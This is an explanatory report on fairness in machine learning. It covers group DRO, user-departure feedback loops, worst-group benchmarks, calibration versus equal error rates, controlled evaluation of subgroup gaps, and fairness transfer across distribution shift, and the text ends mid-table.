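Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets where a shortcut works for most examples. To make Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another,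 and words such as "never" are a misleading clue that it does.

Each group in these tests combines the clue with the right answer, as in "waterbirds on land". The same approach would divide the clinic's patients into four groups, by age and by whether they are ill. The worst-served would be healthy older patients, 13.6% of whom the model wrongly flags. Worst-group error is then the largest of the false positive and false negative rates that equalized odds compares.

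At first group DRO did little good on two of the three datasets. A large neural network can memorise every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the group weights have almost nothing to act on, and it still fails on new waterbirds on land. The remedy was regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as a penalty on large parameter values or stopping the training early. These are the accuracies for the worst-served group on new data:

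| | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Stopping early made ordinary training much worse on the two image datasets. When a model can't fit every example, ordinary training leaves the most errors in the rarest group because errors there raise the average loss least. Group DRO avoided this but lowered average accuracy by one to three points. Models also tend to be less accurate on new data than on training data for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding a constant divided by √(group size) to each group's loss. With a strong penalty on large parameters, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

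### When badly served users leave

A model can also change the mix of groups itself. If a speech recogniser often misunderstands people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it. The company then has fewer recordings of that accent when it retrains the model, which serves the remaining speakers even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues describe each group's size with this rule:

users next round = users this round × fraction who stay + new users

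The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the group's current error rises. A group's share is its number of users divided by the total number of users.

Suppose that each group gains 1,000 new users per round and that the fraction who leave equals the group's error. Suppose also that after each retraining, a group's error is the square of the other group's share, so that it is 25% for both when they are equally large. If group A starts with 5,000 users and group B with 3,000, this happens:

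| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 37.5% | 14.1% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 5,297 | 2,828 | 34.8% | 12.1% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 5,655 | 2,626 | 31.7% | 10.1% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 6,087 | 2,401 | 28.3% | 8.0% | 51.4% |

Over these rounds, the average error falls from 23.4% to 20.3% and the total number of users grows. A manager who saw only those two figures would think the product was improving.

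With 4,000 users in each group, group sizes would hold steady because departures would match arrivals. But that balance is unstable, since any small lead one group gains would grow. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that ordinary retraining can drift away from a fair balance like this when improving the model's fit for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. In their simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost vanished from the data.

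Later researchers generalized such loops in a framework called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it will meet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. A stable model is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest average loss when every model is measured on the data its own deployment would produce. The invented example is a reason for caution about the optimal model, since its average loss may be low only because badly served people have left.

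### Protecting groups nobody has identified

Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimise the loss under the worst reweighting of the training examples within a set distance of the original weights. One possible reweighting gives all the weight to the members of a single group. If the distance is large enough to include it, the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's loss, so keeping the worst-case loss low also keeps the group's loss low, even if nobody knows who is in the group.

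The distance needed to protect a group with share α of the data, measured by chi-square divergence, is (1/α − 1)². This is 16 for a group with a fifth of the data, 81 for a tenth and 9,801 for a hundredth. The developer therefore has to choose the smallest group size to protect, and groups below that size get no guarantee.

In practice, the method minimises the average of (loss − η)² over all examples, counting any example with a loss below the threshold η as zero. With η = 0.5, losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 count as 0, 0.01 and 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst. In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, while under ordinary retraining it collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs.

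Hashimoto and colleagues also ran an experiment with human participants. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Crowdworkers each used one of the systems to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The experiment collected 1,000 responses.

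The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would develop. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. This is reasonable evidence that people leave when a system serves them badly, but the workers were copying assigned tweets and may not have spoken the dialect themselves. The later rounds, where the feedback loop operates, were simulated.

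The method can't distinguish a badly served minority from scattered hard cases or faulty records, since both have high losses. If the high losses belong to unusual members of a group that does well on average, the method focuses on those members. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups in need of protection are known.

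### Benchmarks against simpler methods

The early results compared group DRO mostly with ordinary training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, added some much simpler alternatives. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. They tried 50 settings for each method and dataset. The accuracies here are averages over the four datasets:

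| Method | Group labels for training | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 74 |
| Equal weight for each outcome | No | 76.2% | 39 |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 78.4% | 33 |
| Every group cut to the size of the smallest | Yes | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 39 |

(Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains again with the first model's mistakes repeated many times.)

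Group DRO's lead over the balancing methods came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%. Elsewhere, discarding data worked about as well. On Waterbirds, cutting every group to 56 images left only 224 of the 4,795 but still gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. So few images were probably enough because the network was already trained on a large general image collection. Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' best comparison, so some of group DRO's original advantage may have come from how each team tuned its models.

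All of these figures depend on group labels in the validation set, the data a developer holds back to choose between versions of a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a larger comparison, covering 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. With no group labels at all, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO (which in this case treats each outcome as a group) and 66.2% for the best method. Some methods did worse than ordinary training, one by seven points.

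The gains depended on the kind of shift. The methods helped when the training data contained a misleading clue or when one outcome was much rarer than the other. They helped little when an attribute, such as belonging to a minority, was rare in the training data, and not at all when a group was missing from it. This is disappointing because rare and missing groups are the usual concern in fairness.

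Yang and colleagues reported more encouraging results on choosing a model. A developer without group labels can measure each model's accuracy separately for each outcome and pick the model whose lowest accuracy is highest. Across six datasets, this method came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short.

They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. At the clinic, a lower cut-off would catch more of the ill patients in the group where the model misses most, but a larger share of the patients it flags would be healthy.

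The best methods in this comparison used balanced data to retrain only the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into a prediction. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that such retraining generally leaves average accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

### When the balance of groups matters

Rebalancing can only help if a group's share of the training data affects how well the model serves it. In their work on subgroup balance, Alloula and colleagues proved a limit on that effect. Take people with the same outcome from two groups, and let ε be the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If developers train two versions of the final layer on different shares of the groups, then for either group:

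difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the versions differ by 1 point overall, neither group's accuracy can differ by more than 5 points.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. The share of red digits in the further training made almost no difference, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd. But the share of digits under five mattered a lot, because a model has to recognise a digit to know whether it is odd.

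Alloula and colleagues also tested two large radiology models, each trained on over a million images. Balancing the further training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of procedure or viewing angle raised accuracy by two or three points. A hospital could measure these distances before paying for more data. But the researchers caution that finding no effect from the balance of white and non-white patients doesn't rule out an effect from the balance of narrower ethnic groups.

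Rebalancing the wrong groups can do harm. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help, because the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex. The gap between the sexes disappeared when researchers balanced the test images for these devices.

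Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with a similar flaw and trained 306 models, using four methods and many ways of dividing people into groups. Some groupings improved results greatly, while others made them worse than no correction did. They conclude that a gap between two groups isn't enough reason to train on those groups, and that training on different groups may be the best way to close it.

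Imperfect groups can still help. In a supplementary test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these groups, 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Kim and colleagues adapt TabPFN and similar models, using the model itself to find the groups. Within each outcome, their method clusters training cases that the model represents similarly, then runs group DRO with these clusters as the groups. It changes only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, which control how much weight each labelled case gets in a prediction. For a typical minority case in their simulation, this raised the share of weight given to labelled cases in its own group from 23% to 56%.

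On five standard datasets, including bank marketing and credit card defaults, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Adapting the whole model with ordinary training gave 48.0%, so the gain came from the new objective. Average accuracy across groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%, but this average counts every group equally regardless of size, so it doesn't show that more people got a correct prediction.

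On income data from three American states, the gains were smaller and less reliable. When training and test data came from the same state, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but the Massachusetts figure fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Massachusetts had started with the highest worst-group accuracy of the three. A developer without group labels could not have detected the decline.

### When the worst group has the noisiest outcomes

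Group DRO compares groups by their raw losses, so it keeps adding weight to a group whose outcomes are simply harder to predict. Suppose that the lowest error any available model can reach is 5% for group A and 20% for group B, and that a developer has two models to choose from:

| | A's error | B's error | Worst-group error | Largest excess over the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 20% | 20% | 7 points |
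| Model 2 | 6% | 21% | 21% | 1 point |

The worst-group standard selects model 1, which doubles A's error to reduce B's by one point. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimising the largest excess over a group's best achievable loss, which selects model 2. The paper gives a mathematical example in which group DRO leaves one group 0.21 above its best achievable loss, while the alternative leaves an excess of at most 0.03. It also gives a case where group DRO arguably strikes the better balance, so neither rule is always preferable.

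A group's best achievable loss is hard to estimate when the group is small, and it depends on what the clinic has chosen to measure. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that two groups of patients from the same population can have different best achievable losses just because one group had more tests. The excess-loss rule treats that difference as fixed. If the clinic could order the missing tests, a high raw loss is a reason to do so.

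It can also be unclear which group is worst served. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measures how often a model's set of candidate answers includes the right one. When each group had its own threshold for including an answer, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups had come last equally often. Chance alone can make one group look worst. If four groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 100 people from each, the highest measured rate will average about 13%.

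## The case that equal accuracy is the wrong test

Some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others', so a model can make the best available prediction for every patient and still be wrong more often about one group. Many researchers don't count that as a fault. They judge a model by how close it comes to the best possible predictor, which gives each patient's true risk, and they expect even that predictor to be more accurate for some groups than others.

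### Perfect risk estimates, unequal errors

Take two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, half of the patients have a 10% risk of being ill and half have a 90% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. A model predicts every patient's risk exactly and flags those above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Ill, not flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy, flagged | 50 | 200 |
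| Healthy, not flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |

The risks are calibrated in both groups, but the model fails equalized odds. Its false positive rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and its true positive rate is 90% in A and 60% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and equal error rates conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. Here the error rates differ even though exactly half of each group is ill.

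No rule that uses the same inputs can get B's error rate below 40%, so the only way to equalize the two rates is to make more mistakes about A, for instance by reversing 37.5% of the predictions for A at random. This levelling down adds 300 errors in A and prevents none in B.

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with people who each receive a coin. An algorithm is given each coin's bias and predicts whose coin will land heads. No predictions could be more accurate or, Hedden thinks, fairer, yet the algorithm can violate nearly every statistical criterion of fairness except calibration. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that most of these criteria aren't necessary for fairness in every system, but argues that his example doesn't apply to most current automated decision systems. Hospitals, unlike Hedden's algorithm, don't have the true risks for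 the people they assess.

### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should usually treat people with the same risk alike, whatever their group. Their main example is a judge who decides which defendants to detain before trial. Detention is worthwhile, on their account, if

risk of a violent crime × value of preventing it ≥ cost of detention

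If preventing a crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%. Any rule other than a single cut-off would jail more people than necessary to prevent the same number of crimes.

A single cut-off usually produces unequal error rates across groups. Whether a judge applied the same standard to everyone depends on what happened to defendants near the cut-off, but the false positive rate also counts people far above and far below it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that, because of this problem, comparing the success rates of decisions between groups could be misleading about discrimination.

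Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the problem with defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A model predicted these arrests about equally well in both groups, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. With a cut-off of 25%, Black defendants nevertheless had a much higher false positive rate. Equalizing the two rates at the lowest cost would take cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper gives these two numbers the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense in this order.)

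They also equalized the false positive rates by making the model worse. They gave low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score, which moved many of them below the cut-off. The rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The judge would then detain Black defendants by chance rather than because they posed the highest risk.

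This is a good argument against treating equal false positive rates as proof of a good model, but a weaker defence of the risk scores themselves, because rearrests depend partly on where the police look. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which they think are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor drug crimes.

They don't think calibration is enough either. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could base its scores on postcodes alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas. In the invented example, a model that gave everyone in group A a risk of 50% would be calibrated but useless. The best possible predictor has to use all the information available.

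Accurate risk estimates sometimes need to take group membership into account. In Broward County, women who scored 7 on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended less than half of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A judge who relied on the score would therefore detain some women who were less risky than some of the men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

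### Treating the groups as a distribution shift

Whether a model needs to know a person's group depends on how the groups differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues treat the difference between two groups as a distribution shift, as if one group were the source and the other the target. They describe each kind of shift with a causal graph. In the graphs below, X is the inputs, Y is the outcome and A is the group. A single arrow points from cause to effect, and a double arrow means an unmeasured factor, such as poverty or exposure to pollution, links the two variables.

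| Shift between groups | Graph | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A ↔ X → Y | The inputs | Risk for people with the same inputs |
| Outcome | X → Y ↔ A | Risk for people with the same inputs | The inputs |
| Label | A ↔ Y → X | How common the outcome is | Inputs of people with the same outcome |
| Presentation | Y → X ↔ A | Inputs of people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is |

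The inputs cause the outcome in the top two rows, as smoking causes lung disease, while the outcome causes the inputs in the bottom two, as flu causes a cough. The COMPAS example includes an outcome shift, since men and women with the same score reoffend at different rates. A presentation shift occurs if a disease is equally common in two age groups but causes a fever in one and confusion in the other. Real groups often differ in both ways, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift.

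They then work out which fairness criteria the best possible predictor is guaranteed to meet. Sufficiency means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Separation means that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, which implies equalized odds at any cut-off.

| Shift between groups | Sufficiency, group unknown | Sufficiency, group known | Separation, group unknown | Separation, group known |
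|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation | No | Yes | No | No |

("No" means that the best possible predictor might not meet the criterion, though it may do so in a particular dataset.)

A predictor that takes group membership as an input always achieves sufficiency, because it returns the true risk for people in that group with the same other inputs. Without group membership, a predictor achieves sufficiency only under covariate shift, where people with the same inputs have the same risk whatever their group. Under the other shifts, it averages over groups whose risks differ, so its scores are too high for some groups and too low for others.

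Separation is harder to achieve. Under a label shift, ill people have the same mix of symptoms in every group, so any model that uses only symptoms will give them the same mix of scores, however good or bad the model is. But adding group membership as an input removes this property. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 20% of people without it do, and that in two equally large groups, half of one and a tenth of the other have flu. A model that uses only the cough estimates a 63% risk for everyone who coughs and flags them. In both groups its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%.

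A model that also uses group membership estimates a risk of 80% for coughers in the first group and 31% for those in the second. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags nobody in the second group. That group's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the model now misses everyone in the group who has flu. A doctor would want a lower cut-off, and at 30% the model would again flag everyone who coughs. People who want the best prediction for each group therefore still have to say how bad each kind of mistake is.

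Under any of these shifts, the best possible predictor may perform better on average for some groups than for others, whether or not group membership is one of its inputs. This is true even with unlimited, representative data and a perfect fit, so collecting more of the same data won't necessarily close a gap.

### Comparing people of the same kind

If unequal accuracy is normal, an evaluator needs some way to distinguish a gap that comes from the mix of patients from one that doesn't. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation, which compares a group with a version of the whole population reweighted to resemble it:

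1. Choose a control variable V, such as the inputs.
2. Train a separate model to estimate, from V alone, the probability that a person belongs to group a.
3. Use that probability as the person's weight, so that people who resemble the group on V count for more.
4. Calculate the original model's weighted average performance over the whole population, and subtract it from its ordinary average in the group.

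With m for a person's result on the chosen measure (1 for an error and 0 otherwise, for example), the formulas are

M_a = sum of (weight × m) / sum of weights

T_a = average of m in group a − M_a

If T_a is zero, differences in V are enough to account for the group's performance on that measure.

Suppose a clinic has 800 younger and 200 older patients. Clear scans put each patient's risk at 10% or 90%, while blurred scans put it at 40% or 60%. The best possible predictor is therefore wrong on 10% of clear scans and 40% of blurred ones.

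| | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Blurred scans | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Error rate | 17.5% | 32.5% | 20.5% |

To match the older group, we weight each clear scan by 50/650 and each blurred one by 150/350. The weighted population then has one clear scan for every three blurred ones, as the older group does, and its error rate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%. T is therefore zero, and scan quality accounts for the whole gap.

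If the model instead erred on 50% of older patients' blurred scans, their error rate would be 40% and the weighted population's would be 35.7%, so T would be 4.3 points. T can detect an unexplained gap, but it understates the gap's size because the weighted population includes the older patients themselves. Younger patients with the same mix of scans would have an error rate of 32.5%, which is 7.5 points lower than the older patients' rate.

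The right control variable depends on the causal graph. Controlling for the inputs accounts for the gap under a covariate shift. Controlling for the outcome does so under a label shift, but only if the model doesn't use the group. Under the other shifts, neither is enough, but controlling for the risk score accounts for the gap if the model is the best possible predictor and takes the group as an input. Pfohl and colleagues warned in an earlier workshop version, *Understanding subgroup performance differences of fair predictors using causal models*, that a badly chosen control variable can mislead. For example, a hospital that controlled for how late patients arrived could explain away a gap caused by poor access to doctors.

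Simulations with two groups and a single input tested the theory, using 50,000 simulated people for training and 20,000 others for testing. Controlling for the input removed the gap in the model's loss when the groups differed by a covariate shift, or when their inputs barely overlapped. Controlling for the outcome removed it only under a label shift, and only when the model wasn't given group membership. Giving the model group membership generally improved predictions, except where the theory predicted no improvement, but it often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate while lowering the other. These results are a useful check on the mathematics, but they can't show which shifts are common in practice.

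Pfohl and colleagues used census data from California for two prediction tasks, each with six racial and ethnic groups. The first was to predict which of 950,197 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20.0% among Hispanic people to 50.4% among white people. The second was to predict which of 729,432 people with low incomes had public health insurance. That share ranged from 28.6% among Asian people to 50.7% among Black people.

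Differences in the inputs explained the performance gaps better for income than for insurance, where knowing the group also helped more. In the insurance task, when the model didn't know the group, a given score corresponded to different risks in nearly all the groups, although the scores were only slightly off. In the income task, this happened only in the smallest group, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Adding group membership as an input didn't fix the problem, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest the combined model may have fitted this group badly because the group was so small.

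They recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites their warnings about equal performance and reports the change in each group's error rate as well as the change in the gap. Readers can see whether a gap narrowed because one group did better or the other did worse.

### An opioid model that looked better for Black patients

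A higher score for a minority group can be as misleading as a lower one. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after leaving hospital. Fewer than 5% of the patients were Black, and the researchers expected the model to do worse for them. It did better, and so did a second model for patients who hadn't recently taken opioids:

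| | All surgical patients | No recent opioid use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24,040 | 11,508 |
| White patients | 21,482 | 10,261 |
| Black patients | 1,175 | 487 |
| AUC, white patients | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| AUC, Black patients | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.004 | 0.075 |

(The counts include patients used for training. The AUCs come from later operations that the researchers held back for testing.)

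The AUC measures how well a model ranks people with the outcome above those without it, so it depends on how widely risks vary within a group. In groups A and B above, the model predicts every patient's risk exactly, but the AUC is 0.90 in A and 0.60 in B (counting ties as half). Patients whose risks are 10% and 90% are easier to rank than patients whose risks are all close to 50%.

The Black surgical patients did vary more in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. Ladhania and colleagues therefore matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar white patients and measured the AUC again. The AUC for white patients rose from 0.86 to 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, and was no longer statistically significantly different from the AUC for Black patients. The results were similar for the second model, and when both models were retrained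 on matched patients.

Ladhania and colleagues conclude that differences between the patients can explain much of the gap. That is a little stronger than their numbers support. The gap in the first model shrank from 0.066 to roughly 0.04, so more than half of it may remain. It lost statistical significance partly because matching discarded most of the white patients, which widened their confidence interval from 0.85–0.88 to 0.83–0.94 with one match. The second model is even weaker evidence. If its 2,749 test patients had the same mix as the full sample, only about 116 were Black, and about 15 of those developed persistent opioid use.

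Ladhania and colleagues also suspect "upstream bias", which enters the data before anyone trains a model, for instance through unequal access to care. Matching can show that two groups of patients differ, but not that unfair treatment caused the difference, and they say their results don't prove that it did. Either way, they recommend that anyone who reports an AUC for each group also report a matched comparison.

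Reporting false positives too would help. The first model did better for Black patients on most other measures, but among patients who did not go on to persistent opioid use, it was more likely to wrongly flag Black patients than white patients. Persistent use was more common among Black patients (26% against 20%), which raised their scores. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed the difference in false positives.

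### When a gap is still a warning sign

The argument for the best possible predictor assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. If it isn't, a model can predict the record very well and still be unfair to the people it describes. Obermeyer and colleagues found this in a health care program that predicted cost in place of illness. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, which Pfohl wrote with Vishwali Mhasawade and Alexander D'Amour, considers cases where the relation between the recorded outcome and the true one differs between groups. Pfohl and colleagues explicitly limit their argument about unequal accuracy to data without this problem.

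Better inputs might also remove the difficulty. Group B's error rate of 40% is the minimum only for the inputs the clinic already has. If a new blood test could sort B's patients into those with a 10% risk and those with a 90% risk, B's error rate would fall to 10%, equal to A's, with no harm to A. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag looked for places where new inputs might help. Among people in managerial jobs, their income model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could narrow the gap.

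More training examples can help too. In one experiment, increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between men and women in false negatives by 40%, so a gap found in a small dataset may be avoidable. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) adds a theoretical reason to prefer improving the model. It proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, a more accurate model has less infra-marginality, both overall and within each group.

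But extra inputs can make predictions of the true outcome worse if the recorded outcome is biased. Zanger-Tishler (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, shows that a developer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it correlates with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions. For example, among otherwise similar people, those who live in a heavily patrolled area might be arrested more often even if they commit slightly less crime. Adding the address would then improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

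Some philosophers think a gap can be wrong even when it is unavoidable with today's data, though Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar, describing joint work with Jake Stone, argues that predictions are subject to their own standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions based on them. According to MINT Lab, their research group, worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for moral criticism of a model, whatever its later effects. On this view, a hospital that has always collected less information about group B can't excuse the 40% error rate by saying it did its best with the data it had.

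Selection can also make a test misleading. A clinic's records cover only the people who came to the clinic, and sick people from one group may be less likely to come. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data in both groups, but people with it had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. Among people whose true risk is 20%, the risk in the records would then be 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. A model that fits the records perfectly will underestimate risk in both groups, and by more in the second, but a test on the same records will show perfect calibration.

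The harm from selection depends on what determines who gets into the records. If selection depends only on the inputs and the group, the best possible predictor with access to both remains correct for the whole population. If it depends only on the outcome, scores are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with the group or the inputs, the same score may correspond to different risks in different groups. An evaluator can't tell which case applies from the records alone, and so has to find out how people got into them.

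Reweighting is designed to correct only the mix of people in a test, and other flaws can distort the result more. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured several ways in which an audit of a language model can differ from its real use. Leaving out the inputs linked to a person's group distorted the result 5.3 times as much as testing on the wrong mix of people did, and using a different label distorted it 3.1 times as much.

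A badly fitted model can also pass a controlled evaluation. Suppose a better model could have cut the error rate on blurred scans from 40% to 25%, but the developer didn't try to improve it because most patients had clear scans. The model is equally bad at younger and older patients' blurred scans, so T is still zero. Yet three quarters of the older patients have blurred scans, compared with a quarter of the younger ones, so the poor fit adds about 11 points to the older group's error rate and about 4 to the younger group's. Pfohl and colleagues warn of this and say that separating poor fit from unavoidable error is a problem for future work.

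The problem is worst when the inputs reveal a person's group. If all older patients had blurred scans and all younger ones had clear scans, the weights would select only the older patients. The method would then compare them with themselves, and T would be zero however badly the model performed on them. This could matter for chest X-rays, because models can often recognise a patient's race from them.

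Some methods can identify part of the poor fit. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recalibrates a model's scores within each group and measures how much of the gap disappears. In a set of intensive-care records, the model was better at telling high-risk from low-risk patients among African Americans than in the comparison group, but its scores for them were further from the true risks. The poor calibration outweighed the advantage, but recalibration can correct it without new inputs. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a tool that searches for badly served subgroups and splits each gap into systematic bias and variance. Neither method shows how low a group's error could go with a better model, because that requires estimating the best possible predictor.

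The predictor that is best on today's data may also not be the best one to deploy. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) considers cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and where the link between group and outcome may change. The most accurate predictor for the source population generally fails separation, which requires equal error rates across groups. But among predictors whose performance stays the same when that link changes, the best one satisfies separation. A developer who expects such a change may therefore not have to choose between equal error rates and the best stable performance.

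## When fairness measured before deployment should carry over

A developer can measure fairness only on data that already exist. If the clinic's model has equal error rates for older and younger patients this year, someone still has to judge whether the rates will be equal at a new branch or in five years. Whether fairness carries over depends on which fairness property the developer measured and which part of the data changes. For some combinations, researchers have proved that the property will still hold, so the developer can rely on it without data from the new site.

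### What has to stay the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) collects three such conditions from earlier work. In the formulas below, V is the inputs the model uses, Y is the true outcome, A is the group, and S indicates whether a person belongs to the source or the target. "Y ⊥ S given V" means that once we know V, knowing S tells us nothing more about Y.

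| What carries over | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error for people with given inputs | Y ⊥ S given V | People with the same inputs have the same risk in both populations |
| Demographic parity gap | V ⊥ S given A | Each group has the same mix of inputs in both populations |
| Equalized odds gap | V ⊥ S given Y and A | People with the same group and the same true outcome have the same mix of inputs in both populations |

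The two fairness conditions are based on the fact that a model's prediction depends only on its inputs. If ill older patients at the branch have the same mix of inputs as those at the old clinic, the model will flag the same share of them.

The condition on error applies to error at given inputs, not to the average over a population. At the earlier clinic, where the best possible predictor is wrong on 10% of clear scans and 40% of blurred ones, the error rate was 32.5% for older patients and 17.5% for younger ones. If 90% of older patients at a new site have blurred scans, instead of 75%, their error rate rises to 37%. With the younger patients' rate unchanged, the gap grows from 15 points to 19.5, even though a scan of a given quality is as informative as before.

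Applied to the kinds of shift in this report, for a model that takes the group as one of its inputs, the conditions give these answers:

| What changes | Error at given inputs | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the groups' shares | Same | Same | Same |
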